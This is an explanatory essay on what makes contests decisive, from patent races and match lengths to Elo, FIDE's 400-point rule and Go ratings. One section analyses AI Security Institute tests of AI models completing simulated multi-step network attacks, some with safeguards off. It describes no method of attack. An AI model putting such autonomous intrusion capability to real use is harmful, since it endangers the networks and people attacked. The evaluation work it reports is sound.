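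In their patent race, the first firm to produce a design wins, regardless of the design's quality. A firm's spending sets its hazard rate, meaning its chance of success per unit of time if nobody has succeeded yet. A firm with a hazard rate of 12% a year beats one with 10% a year 12/22, or 55%, of the time. Baye and Hoppe get the ratio form when the hazard rate is spending to the power m, with m no greater than 1, the discount rate is close to zero, and the prize is at most n²/(n − 1) for n firms, or 4 for two firms. The limit on the prize keeps each firm's equilibrium spending at 1 or less, so the hazard rate stays between 0 and 1, as the model requires.

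Both models give research contests an m of 1 or less. An argument that a research race is much steeper must explain why money buys better trials as well as more of them. If a firm that doubles its budget gets twice as many trials, and each is worth two of the old ones, m is 2. If the extra trials mostly repeat ideas the firm has already tried, m falls below 1.

The rule for combining draws matters just as much. Suppose the value of each design is random, with a standard deviation equal to its mean (an exponential distribution). Against a firm with 100 designs, a firm with 120 has a 55% chance of having the best design but a 91% chance of having the higher total value. A patent office rewards the best design, whereas a market in which every design sells on its merits rewards something closer to the total.

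### How repetition sharpens the odds

Luck averages out over a long match, so a small edge in each game becomes a larger edge in the match. The table shows the stronger side's chance of winning the match when the games are independent.

| Chance per game | Best of 7 | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 61% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 71% | 98% | nearly 100% |

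If the stronger side wins each game with probability ½ + ε, its expected lead after n games is 2εn wins, with a standard deviation of about √n. The expected lead is therefore about 2ε√n standard deviations, so playing four times as many games has the same effect as doubling the edge ε. A side that wins 55% of its games needs a match of about 160 games to have a 90% chance of winning it, and a side that wins 51% needs about 4,100.

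The square-root rule also applies to m. Near even odds, a best-of-n match multiplies the log-odds of a single game, and therefore m, by about 0.8√n. If a single game has m = 1, a best-of-101 match behaves like a contest with m of about 8. A value of m therefore means little unless the length of the contest is also given.

Low-scoring sports are noisier than high-scoring ones for the same reason. Suppose one team scores 20% more often than the other, and that scores arrive independently at a steady rate. In a match with averages of 1.5 goals against 1.25, the stronger team wins 43% of the time, draws 25% and loses 32%, for an expected score of 0.56. If the averages are 60 against 50, its expected score is 0.83. The second match has 40 times as many scores, so the stronger team's average lead is about 6.3 times as large in standard deviations. In real matches, teams that are ahead change their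 tactics, but this is unlikely to offset a 40-fold difference in scoring.

### When rounds are not independent

Repetition averages out only the luck that changes from round to round. Suppose the better player has a 55% chance of winning each game, but a tenth of the variance in the difference between the players' performances comes from something that lasts the whole match, such as illness or a flaw in one player's preparation. The better player's chance of winning the match then never rises above about 65%, however many games they play. A luck share that applies to whole matches sets a similar ceiling.

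Players can also react to the score. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies two players who fight a series of battles and choose how much effort to put into each. An early win, even a lucky one, discourages the player who is behind, so the leader can win with less effort. Take a best-of-three match between identical players, with m = 1 and a prize of 100. The paper's formulas imply that each player puts 16.4 into the first battle. In the second, the loser of the first puts in 4.7 and the winner puts in 14.1. The winner of the first battle wins the match 87.5% of the time, compared with 75% if the later battles were even.

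Discouragement after losing the first battle helps both the better player and the luckier one. A player with a 55% chance of winning each battle at equal effort wins a best-of-three match 57% of the time if neither player's effort changes, and 63% of the time if both choose their effort as in the model. The first battle is worth more to him because winning it would discourage his opponent, so he puts more effort into it.

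The effect can be extreme in a tug-of-war, where a player has to get a set number of wins ahead. Deng and colleagues prove that the leader's chance of winning the next battle approaches certainty as the lead grows, even if the finish is a long way off. The effect weakens when an early lead can disappear. If the prize goes to the first player to win a long run of battles in a row, one loss wipes out the leader's progress, so both players keep trying. A chance event that sends the contest back to the start can also keep both players trying.

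Contests that take place at the same time can also be linked. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) reviews Colonel Blotto games, in which two players divide limited budgets among several contests and the higher spender wins each one. A player with a budget of 120 would always beat a player with 100 in a single contest. But if the richer player spends 40 on each of three contests and the poorer player spends 50, 50 and 0, the poorer player wins two of them. A predictable division of the budget is easy to exploit, so both players generally have to randomise. Splitting a contest into parts therefore makes it less decisive if the weaker player can choose where to concentrate.

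### Chains in which every step must succeed

A player can lose 50 games in a best-of-101 match and still win, but a burglar facing five locks must get past all of them. If a plan needs N steps, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole plan succeeds with probability p^N. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that at 99% per step, the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps.

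If all 32 steps in a chain must succeed, a 96.3% chance per step gives a 30% chance overall, and 98.4% gives 60%. The ratio of the overall chances is the ratio of the per-step chances raised to the power 32, so the number of steps acts as the exponent m. If two teams start attempts at random moments, equally often, and the first to complete the chain wins, the better team's odds are 2 to 1, although it is only about two percentage points more reliable at each step.

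The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10. If the steps were equally difficult and independent, a rise in the chance of completing each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would account for this doubling.

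Ten runs of each version are too few to be sure of any improvement. If the two versions were equally good and 9 of their 20 runs succeeded, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from 2 successes in 10 runs in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) to 3 in 10 in AISI's May report.

The steps are almost certainly not equally hard and independent. At 96.3% per step, a run would complete about 18 steps on average before its first failure, but the April model averaged 22. Its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps, compared with the 12 or so that the formula predicts. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, averaged 16 steps. If the steps were equally hard, about two in ten of its runs would have been complete, but none were. Both results suggest that the early steps are easier and that a few later ones stop most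 runs.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* supports the same conclusion. GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether a stall like this means the model lacks the skill for one particular step or can't keep a long plan going. The difference matters because, if the whole difficulty lay in two hard steps, raising the overall success rate from 30% to 60% would take an improvement from 55% to 77% on each of them, rather than two percentage points on every step.

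The runs also allow second attempts. AISI lets a model use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), and models complete more steps when they can use more. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives a formula for the chance of finishing an N-step chain when an agent can make r independent attempts at each step, each with probability p of success: [1 − (1 − p)^r]^N. An agent with an 80% chance per attempt finishes a 32-step chain 0.08% of the time with one attempt per step, and 77% of the time with three. Retries only help if the agent notices that a step has failed and can still try again.

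When steps depend on each other, multiplying their success probabilities can give too low or too high a chance that all of them succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two steps depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so the product is ¼, but the true chance is ½ if both need heads and 0 if one needs heads and the other tails.

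Measurements of AI agents conflict on which direction is more common. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. The models passed 93% of the single tasks, and their pass rate on 20-task chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the single-task rates predicts. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final answer, the final state and the earlier results that later tasks need. Successful runs typically used 14 calls to get through a 20-task chain, so many of the links were not really necessary.

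*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found the opposite pattern. Average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from a mistake. The paper presents this as evidence that the risk of failure rises during a run. But the average includes steps after an agent's first mistake, so it would fall even if the risk of a first mistake stayed constant. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a similar effect in a coding agent that used the older model GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

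The chance of completing a chain always exactly equals the chance of the first step times the chance of the second given that the first succeeded, and so on. The 96.3% is therefore still correct as the geometric mean of these conditional chances. But you can't use it to predict how the same model would do on a chain of 16 or 64 steps, and you can't get it by testing each step in isolation.

AISI's simulated network also had no active defenders, and triggering an alert had no consequences for the model. So 60% is the chance of completing a task, not of beating an opponent. A defender could halve the chance of a successful attack by lowering the attacker's success rate at each step of the chain from 98.4% to 96.3%.

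Chains can produce sudden jumps between generations of models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted route in. With their safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while their predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 and 12 of 12, and reports that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate of about 80%.

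### What more rivals do to a lead

The 71% chance that a 20% lead gives at m = 5 falls to 22% against nine equal rivals. If N rivals all have the same input, the favourite's log-odds are

$$m\ln\frac{C_1}{C_2}-\ln N$$

so each doubling of the number of rivals takes 0.69 off the log-odds. At m = 5, a 20% lead is worth 0.91, which two rivals nearly use up.

| Number of equal rivals | Chance with a 20% lead, m = 5 | Chance with a 20% lead, m = 20 | Lead needed for an even chance, m = 5 |
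|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 97% | none |
| 2 | 55% | 95% | 15% |
| 9 | 22% | 81% | 55% |
| 99 | 2.5% | 28% | 151% |

The favourite has to beat the luckiest of its rivals, not a typical one. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* gives this as the reason the distribution of luck matters so much. The best shock among the other players gets larger as their number grows, and the tail of the distribution determines how quickly. If the shocks are normal, and small enough that the favourite has a 71% chance against one rival, it has a 28% chance against nine, compared with 22% under a distribution that produces extremely lucky days more often.

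The formula treats each rival's luck as independent. If nine firms license the same technology or copy the same leader, their luck is correlated, and the favourite may effectively face two or three independent rivals.

### A checklist for decisiveness

| Feature of the contest | Effect on the stronger side's chance | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| Performance varies little from day to day | Raises it | m is 1.28 divided by the standard deviation of the log of the shock |
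| Both sides face the same conditions | Raises it | Only the difference between the shocks counts |
| Only the best attempt counts | Keeps it low | m = 1 in the number of attempts |
| The total of many rounds or scores counts | Raises it | Multiply m by about 0.8√n for a best-of-n match |
| Some luck lasts the whole match | Caps it | More rounds don't help |
| The side that is behind can give up | Raises it, but also rewards early luck | Look at what sides do after losing the first round |
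| The weaker side chooses where to fight | Lowers it | Compare strength at each point of attack, not in total |
| Every step of a long chain must succeed | Makes small differences in skill matter more | Raise the ratio of step chances to the power N |
| A side can notice failures and retry | Makes small differences in skill matter less | Replace p with 1 − (1 − p)^r |
| The judge or the rules leave room for chance | Lowers it | Ask whether the better performance always wins |
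| There are many independent rivals | Lowers it | Subtract ln N from the log-odds |

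## Read the odds from a chess or Go rating

Because a rating gap already reflects how decisive the game is, a single formula turns it into an expected score.

### From a rating gap to an expected score

If player A has an Elo rating of $R_A$ and player B has $R_B$, then A's expected score is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

If A is 200 points ahead, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is 0.316. A's expected score is then 1/(1 + 0.316), or 76%.

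| Rating gap | Odds | Expected score by the formula | Expected score in FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 92% |
| 600 | 31.6 to 1 | 97% | 98% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% | 100% |

Each extra 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.78. Between well-matched players, a lead of 10 points adds about 1.4 percentage points to the expected score. The 400 in the Elo formula is a convention, which ChessBase India's *The origin and accuracy of Elo rating* attributes partly to an earlier rating system and partly to convenience.

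The formula is the ratio form in disguise. Give each player a strength of 10 to the power R/400, and it becomes

$$E_A=\frac{10^{R_A/400}}{10^{R_A/400}+10^{R_B/400}}$$

A player rated 2400 has a strength of 1,000,000 and a player rated 2200 has about 316,000, so the stronger player's expected score is 1,000,000/1,316,000, which is again 76%. The formula is the ratio form with m = 1 when applied to these strengths, and the difference form with k = 0.00576 per rating point when applied to the ratings.

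The formula also gives the rating gap from a score. A player who scores a fraction p against an opponent is ahead by 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) points, so a 75% score implies a lead of 191 points.

The last column of the table comes from the World Chess Federation (FIDE). FIDE (2023) looks up expected scores in a fixed table, which is closer to the normal curve from Elo's book than to the logistic formula. For example, a 95% score converts to a lead of 470 points in FIDE's table, 465 on Elo's normal curve and 512 by the formula. Above 735 points, FIDE's table rounds the stronger player's expected score up to 100%, while the formula still gives the weaker player more than one point in a hundred games.

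A perfect score doesn't determine the rating gap, because any sufficiently large gap could produce it. FIDE's table lists it as a notional 800 points. A newcomer's first rating is the average rating of their opponents plus the gap that their score implies, so a newcomer who wins all five games against opponents rated 1700 would start at 2500. FIDE prevents this by adding two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800. The newcomer's score becomes 6 out of 7, the opponents' average becomes 1729, and the first rating comes out at 2038.

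### How a result changes the rating

After a game, the player's new rating is

$$R'=R+K\,(S-E)$$

where S is the actual score (1, ½ or 0), E is the expected score and K sets how far one result can move the rating. FIDE uses K = 40 for newcomers until they have played 30 games, and for juniors on less than 2300. Other players have K = 20 until they reach 2400, and K = 10 from then on, even if they drop below 2400 again.

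Suppose a player rated 2200 beats a player rated 2400. The winner had an expected score of 0.24 and a K of 20, so he gains 20 × 0.76 = 15.2 points. The loser has a K of 10 and loses 10 × 0.76 = 7.6 points. The first player would have gained 5.2 points from a draw and lost 4.8 from a defeat. If 0.24 is right and no games are drawn, his gains and losses cancel out over time, because 0.24 × 15.2 equals 0.76 × 4.8.

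If the rating is too low, the player scores more than expected, and the rating rises until the actual and expected scores match. Against opponents of similar strength at K = 20, each game corrects about 2.9% of the remaining error on average. The error therefore halves in about 24 games, compared with 12 at K = 40 and 48 at K = 10.

Luck moves a rating more when K is large. If a player's strength never changed, and he only played accurately rated opponents of equal strength and never drew, his rating would still wander around its true value. The standard deviation would be about 60 points at K = 40, 42 at K = 20 and 30 at K = 10. The difference between two such ratings at K = 20 would have a standard deviation of about 59 points, so a 50-point lead on the rating list could easily be luck. Draws reduce this noise but don't remove it.

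### Why an expected score is not a chance of winning

The expected score counts a draw as half a win:

$$E=P(\text{win})+\tfrac12P(\text{draw})$$

To get the chance of winning, subtract half the chance of a draw. That chance rises with the players' level. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) quotes figures from the chess statistician Jeff Sonas of less than 25% for the lowest-rated players and more than 60% for strong grandmasters. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, used about 2.1 million games between players on 2000 or more. Equally rated players drew between 35% and 55% of them, with more draws at higher ratings. Berg fitted this formula:

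$$P(\text{draw})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=-1.627+0.0006955\,R_{\text{white}}-0.004668\,|R_{\text{white}}-R_{\text{black}}|$$

If a grandmaster rated 2800 plays White against one rated 2700, z is −0.146 and the chance of a draw is 46%. The Elo formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 64%. A draw scores half a point, so his chance of winning is 64% − 23%, or 41%, and his chance of losing is 13%.

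Berg also found that having White is worth about 35 rating points. With that included, the odds depend on who moves first:

| Player on 2800 against player on 2700 | Wins | Draws | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours ignored | 41% | 46% | 13% |
| Stronger player has White | 45% | 46% | 8% |
| Stronger player has Black | 37% | 45% | 18% |

The favourite wins no more than half of the games in any of the three rows, but he wins about three for every one he loses. The Elo odds for a 100-point gap are lower, at 1.78 to 1, because they compare expected points, and draws make the ratio of the two players' points more even by giving each player half a point.

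Draws also make a long match more predictable, because they make each game's score vary less. Over 14 games with the probabilities in the first row, the stronger player wins the match 91% of the time and loses it 4% of the time. If the expected score per game were still 64% but there were no draws, those figures would be 79% and 9%.

Berg's draw formula is an approximation for players rated between about 2000 and 2800, and it can give impossible results when the rating gap is large. If a 2800 player has White against a 2300 player, the formula gives a 12% chance of a draw, while the Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected score of 5.3%. A draw counts as half a point, so draws alone would contribute 6%, which makes the weaker player's chance of winning slightly negative.

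### FIDE's 400-point rule

When FIDE updates ratings, its 400-point rule counts any larger gap as 400 points, so the favourite's expected score never exceeds 92%. A grandmaster with K = 10 therefore gained at least 0.8 points for every win, however weak the opponent.

According to the Chess.com article *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*, a player could use the rule only once per tournament from January 2022 to February 2024. FIDE lifted that limit in March 2024. Since 1 October 2025, the rule has applied only to players rated below 2650, and FIDE uses the full rating gap for everyone else.

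FIDE said the latest change was for fairness among the top players and affected about 70 grandmasters. Its chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, said more bluntly, "No more farming." ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* explains that players above 2650 rarely meet much weaker opponents, whereas grandmasters between 2500 and 2650 often face them in the large open tournaments where they make much of their living.

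The change matters most when the gap is very large. When a player rated 2800 faces one rated 2000, FIDE's table gives the stronger player an expected score of 100%, so a win adds nothing to their rating, a draw lowers it by 5 points and a loss lowers it by 10. Under the old rule, the same results changed it by +0.8, −4.2 and −9.2.

In rapid and blitz chess, which have shorter time limits, some games between mismatched players don't count for ratings. Since December 2024, under FIDE's *Change in Rapid & Blitz Rating Regulations* (2024), a game is unrated if the gap is 600 points or more and one of the players is above 2600. For smaller gaps, the 400-point limit still applies.

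### How well chess ratings predict results

*The Elo rating system* (Sonas, 2011) compared expected and actual scores in 1.54 million games, virtually every game that FIDE rated between October 2007 and August 2010. Favourites scored lower than the Elo formula predicts. They scored about 76% instead of the predicted 80% in 3,180 games with a 240-point gap, and about 70% instead of 73% in 4,642 games with a 180-point gap.

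At every rating gap, the favourite scored about as well as the logistic curve predicts for five-sixths of that gap. Sonas found that the curve fitted the results very well when he multiplied the gap by five-sixths. In the difference form, this makes k about 0.0048 per rating point instead of 0.00576.

The 92% ceiling set by the 400-point rule was a little too high for favourites who were 400 points ahead, who scored 88.2% in 836 games, but too low for those who were 700 to 900 points ahead, who scored between 98% and 100%. Sonas concluded that the rule had no statistical justification and that players could exploit it, gaining 5 to 10 rating points for every ten games against opponents rated that far below them.

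Favourites score below their predicted odds partly because ratings are noisy. A player with a high rating has probably had some good luck recently, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next game. This effect is small, though. If the true strengths in a pool of players have a standard deviation of 200 points and the ratings are off by 42, the true gap is on average only about 4% smaller than the rating gap, not the 17% implied by the five-sixths factor. Young players who improve faster than their ratings can follow probably add to the shortfall. A reader commenting on Sonas's article suggested that the 400-point rule also contributed, by giving strong players points they hadn't earned. If so, the five-sixths factor partly reflects the rule and should move closer to 1 now that the rule no longer covers elite players.

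Sonas also admits he was wrong in 2002 to recommend replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line, which he had based on games between strong players. The straight line still appears in the newer data when both players are rated above 2200, but that restriction excludes more than 80% of the games.

In newer data, Berg found an error in the same direction as Sonas did, and of roughly the same size. A favourite with White scores more than the formula predicts when the gap is small, but not when the opponent is rated 417 points lower. At that gap, the favourite scores about 88% averaged over both colours, while the formula predicts 92%. In Berg's example, a player rated 2400 has White against Magnus Carlsen, then rated 2872. The fitted model predicts that the weaker player will score like someone rated 2573.

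Sonas argued in *What's Wrong With the Elo System?* that FIDE's expected scores are more realistic against some opponents than others, and that the problem gets worse each year. His example is a player rated 1950 who suspects that he can game the system to raise his rating.

In March 2024 FIDE tried to fix this with a one-time increase to every rating below 2000, equal to 40% of its distance from 2000. A player rated 1950 moved up to 1970 and a player rated 1450 to 1670, which cut the gap between them from 500 points to 300. The stronger player's expected score fell from 92%, the maximum under the 400-point rule, to 85%.

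For chess engines, the formula errs in the opposite direction. In nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900, Berg found that the stronger engine did better than the formula predicts. A 3400 engine playing White against a 3200 engine performed as if its lead were 119 points larger, and having White accounts for about 39 of those points. A correction learned from human games would therefore make engine forecasts worse.

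To estimate the odds of a human game, it is reasonable to take five-sixths of the rating gap, then add 35 points for White or subtract 35 for Black. A player who is 240 points ahead has an expected score of about 79% with White and 72% with Black, compared with 80% from the plain formula. The five-sixths factor comes from games played before the 2024 reform, so it may now overcorrect for players below 2000.

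The same evidence suggests that the 2025 rule overshoots. FIDE's table gives a player above 2650 an expected score of 94% against someone 450 points weaker, but five-sixths of that gap is 375 points, for which the table gives 91%. The stronger player would lose about 0.3 rating points per game on average, whereas under the old rule he roughly broke even. At gaps of 800 points, the full table is much closer to the results than the 92% ceiling was.

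### The European Go formula

Go players have ranks instead of titles. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and move down in number to 1 kyu as they improve, then up from 1 dan. Most modern games of Go can't end in a draw because the second player receives compensation that includes half a point, so a player's expected score is their chance of winning.

The European Go Federation gives 1 dan a rating of 2100 and puts 100 points between neighbouring ranks. That makes 1 kyu 2000, 20 kyu 100 and 30 kyu −900. Since April 2021 it has calculated a player's chance of winning with a formula that the code of docs.rs' *skillratings 0.29.0*, an open-source library of rating systems, writes with logarithms. It simplifies to

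$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=\left(\frac{3300-R_2}{3300-R_1}\right)^7$$

This is a ratio form with m = 7, applied to how far each player is below 3300. If one player is 800 points below 3300 and the other is 700 below, the stronger player's odds of winning are (800/700)⁷, or 2.55 to 1. The formula has no meaning for a player rated 3300 or more.

A gap of 100 points therefore counts for more the closer the players are to the ceiling:

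| Players one rank apart | Chance of the stronger player | Equivalent gap in Elo points | Chance under the system before 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kyu and 29 kyu | 54% | 29 | not rated |
| 20 kyu and 19 kyu | 56% | 39 | 62% |
| 10 kyu and 9 kyu | 58% | 57 | 66% |
| 1 dan and 2 dan | 65% | 106 | 73% |
| 5 dan and 6 dan | 72% | 162 | 78% |

A 16 kyu beats a 20 kyu 72% of the time, as often as a 6 dan beats a 5 dan. The forum post *2021 Rating and rank adjustments* puts each rank between 30 kyu and 5 kyu at 30 to 70 Elo points, which matches the formula.

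The last column comes from the European Go Database's *EGF Official ratings system*, which describes the older rules. Those rules used an ordinary difference form, and the federation looked up its steepness in a table by the weaker player's rating. The new curve is flatter at every level.

The European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission* (2020) gives the reasons for the change. The commission had twenty years of results, so it could fit the curve to observed win rates. It also wanted to stop ratings from deflating, which happens when improving players take points from established ones. Someone who was 2 dan in 2000 could be 1 dan in 2020 without playing any worse. The commission's text puts a 5 dan's chance of beating a player one grade stronger at around 20%, but both its interim and final formulas give 28%.

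The switch changed almost everyone's rating. An announcement reproduced in the forum thread *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*, by jlt and gennan, gives the example of a 1 kyu whose rating rose from 1992 to 2068, which made him a 1 dan. His play had not improved, so you can learn little about a player's progress by comparing a European rating from 2020 with one from 2022.

Updates work much as in chess, but the equivalent of K falls smoothly as the rating rises, from about 84 at 20 kyu to 11 at 4 dan. To offset deflation, each game also adds a small bonus, about 5.5 points at 20 kyu and close to zero for strong dan players.

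### Handicap stones and the meaning of a rank

In a handicap game, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. The federation adds 100 × (H − 0.5) points to that player's rating, where H is the number of stones. It subtracts the half because a "one-stone" handicap only means moving first without giving the opponent the usual compensation, which is worth about half a move.

A player rated 1850 has a 3.4% chance of beating a player rated 2400 in an even game. With five handicap stones, the formula treats the weaker player as rated 1850 + 450 = 2300, which raises the chance to 32%. Six stones would give each player a 50% chance.

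The same gap in rank gives strong and weak players different odds because ranks measure handicaps. One rank is worth about one stone at every level, but a stone's effect on the chance of winning depends on how strong the players are. According to the European Go Database, this is because stronger players play more consistently.

The formula gives the size of that difference. Near a given rating R, the curve is almost a difference form with k = 7/(3300 − R), where each side's performance has a standard deviation of 1.28/k. That standard deviation is about 147 rating points, or one and a half stones, at 5 dan and about 590 points, or nearly six stones, at 20 kyu. A one-stone advantage therefore matters much less to a 20 kyu player than to a 5 dan.

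The handicap rule doesn't account for this difference. With five stones, it gives the player rated 1850 the steepness of a player rated 2300, as if the stones had made his play more consistent. The formula therefore probably underestimates the weaker player's chance when the stones don't fully cover the gap.

### Testing ratings on the AlphaGo matches

The matches between versions of AlphaGo, a Go program that the AI company DeepMind retired in 2017, are still a good test of what a rating gap predicts, because DeepMind published both the ratings and the scores.

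*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, published in *Nature* in 2017, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself. Its final version was rated 5,185. AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals online, was rated 4,858, and AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, was rated 3,739. These are Elo ratings, unrelated to the European scale, which stops at 3,300.

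AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, so the formula predicts that it would win 87 games out of 100. It won 89 and lost 11, which is consistent with the prediction because luck alone would make the number of wins vary by about 3.4 games. The test was fair because DeepMind had calculated the ratings from a separate tournament with five seconds per move, while the match allowed each side two hours.

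Even a hundred games leave the rating gap uncertain. With no other evidence, 89 wins would suggest a lead of 363 points, but any lead from about 260 to 470 would be compatible with the score.

The 100 to 0 win over AlphaGo Lee is a much weaker test. The version of AlphaGo Zero that played that match had trained for only three days, while the version rated 5,185 had trained for 40. If the 40-day version had played, its lead of 1,446 points would have meant odds of about 4,100 to 1, and a clean sweep would have been almost certain. But a player with a 1,000-point lead also sweeps a hundred games 73% of the time, and one with a 700-point lead does so 17% of the time. The score only shows that the lead was probably more than about 600 points.

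A published gap of 1,400 points therefore comes from a chain of programs in between, since such a match can't produce it. Each program in the chain loses some games to the next, and the calculation assumes that odds multiply along the chain. The win over AlphaGo Master tested one link, where the weaker program still won often enough for its wins to be counted.

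## Estimate decisiveness from results

To turn a lead in money, troops or working hours into a win probability, you need a value of m, which you don't need for a rating gap. You can estimate m from past contests if you know who won and how much each side committed. The standard tool is logistic regression, which finds the m that makes the recorded wins and losses most probable.

### The procedure

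1. List the contests. For each one, record the winner and both inputs as they stood before the contest began.
2. Call one side "side 1" by a rule that has nothing to do with the result, such as the attacker, the home team or a coin toss.
3. For the ratio form, regress the result (1 if side 1 won, 0 if it lost) on the logarithm of the input ratio. The slope is m.
4. For the difference form, regress the same results on the input difference. The slope is k.
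5. Compare how probable the recorded results are under the two fitted curves.

The equation in step 3 is

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}=b+m\ln\frac{C_1}{C_2}$$

where $e^b$ is side 1's odds when the inputs are equal. A home team or a defending army will often have a b above zero.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong because old battle records list a winner and a loser. If the winner always became side 1, the regression would predict a win for side 1 whatever the inputs. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, randomly entered each battle as either a win or a loss. As a check, Hwang also entered all 315 battles twice, once from each side, and corrected the standard errors because the second entries add no new information.

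Jia and colleagues repeat the economist Uwe Sunde's advice to estimate decisiveness preferably from contests between individuals rather than teams, and with two sides rather than many. Team members can leave the work to one another, and when there are three or more sides, some may cooperate against the others.

### A worked example

In 100 contests, one side always has twice the other's input, and it wins 80 times. Its odds are 80/20, or 4 to 1, so

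$$m=\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 2}=\frac{1.386}{0.693}=2$$

The standard error of the log-odds is the square root of 1/80 + 1/20, which is 0.25. Dividing by 0.693 gives a standard error of 0.36 for m, and a 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) of about 1.3 to 2.7. A side with a 20% lead has a 59% chance of winning if m = 2, 56% if m = 1.3, and 62% if m = 2.7.

If the inputs were 200 and 100 every time, the difference form fits just as well, with k = 1.386/100, or 0.0139 per unit. Suppose the stronger side then wins 82 of 100 more contests at 400 against 200. The ratio form predicts 80 wins, and the difference form predicts 94 because the lead in units has doubled.

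Fitting each formula to all 200 contests gives a best m of 2.09 and a best k of 0.0092. This k is a compromise that implies 71 wins in the smaller contests and 86 in the larger ones. The log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the recorded results) is −97.2 for the ratio form and −99.8 for the difference form, so the results are about 13 times as probable under the best ratio formula as under the best difference formula.

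Jia and colleagues recommend a related measure, the Bayes factor, which averages the probability of the results over all possible values of the parameter instead of using only the best-fitting one. If every value of the log-odds at 200 against 100 is equally plausible before the results are known, the Bayes factor here is about 19. On the statistician Harold Jeffreys's scale, a factor between 10 and 100 is strong evidence.

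Jia and colleagues also warn that the contest functions are practically indistinguishable with real data, but the evidence they cite concerns the logistic and normal curves, which have nearly the same shape. A 1965 comparison favoured the normal curve, a 1966 comparison favoured the logistic on all six of its data sets, and a 1983 survey concluded that a reliable test would need an unrealistic amount of data. The ratio and difference forms are much easier to tell apart, as the 200 contests above show.

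### How many contests you need

Suppose you want to know whether a player is better than an even opponent. The usual standards are 5% significance and 80% power. At most 5% of tests should report a difference when there is none, and at least 80% should detect one when the player's true chance is p. The number of games required is then about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

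For p = 0.55, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.42 and the bottom is 0.05, which gives about 780 games.

| True chance of winning | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

Estimating m is a slightly different problem, because a contest between nearly equal sides says little about how much inputs matter. The standard error of m, when all n contests have the same input ratio and b is zero, is

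$$\frac{1}{\ln(C_1/C_2)\,\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

If m is really 1, estimating it with a standard error of 0.25 takes about 1,940 contests at a 20% lead, 150 at two to one and 37 at nine to one. At a hundred to one the number rises again, to 77, because the weaker side hardly ever wins. Contests are most informative when the favourite wins about 92% of the time. Relying on such contests assumes that the curve holds at large gaps, so a sensible data set also includes some moderate gaps.

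### When you know only the results

Chess players don't come with a measured input. The Bradley–Terry model handles this by treating each player's strength as an unknown to estimate. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times player i beat player j, the probability of the whole set of results, called the likelihood, is

$$L=\prod_{i,j}\left(\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}\right)^{w_{ij}}$$

where $s_i$ is player i's strength. The best estimates are the strengths that make L as large as possible. At that point every player's expected number of wins equals their actual number.

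Suppose A beats B 3–1, B beats C 3–1, and A and C split their four games, so A has 5 wins, B has 4 and C has 3. Start with every strength at 1 and recalculate each one as

$$s_i=\frac{\text{wins of }i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(s_i+s_j)}$$

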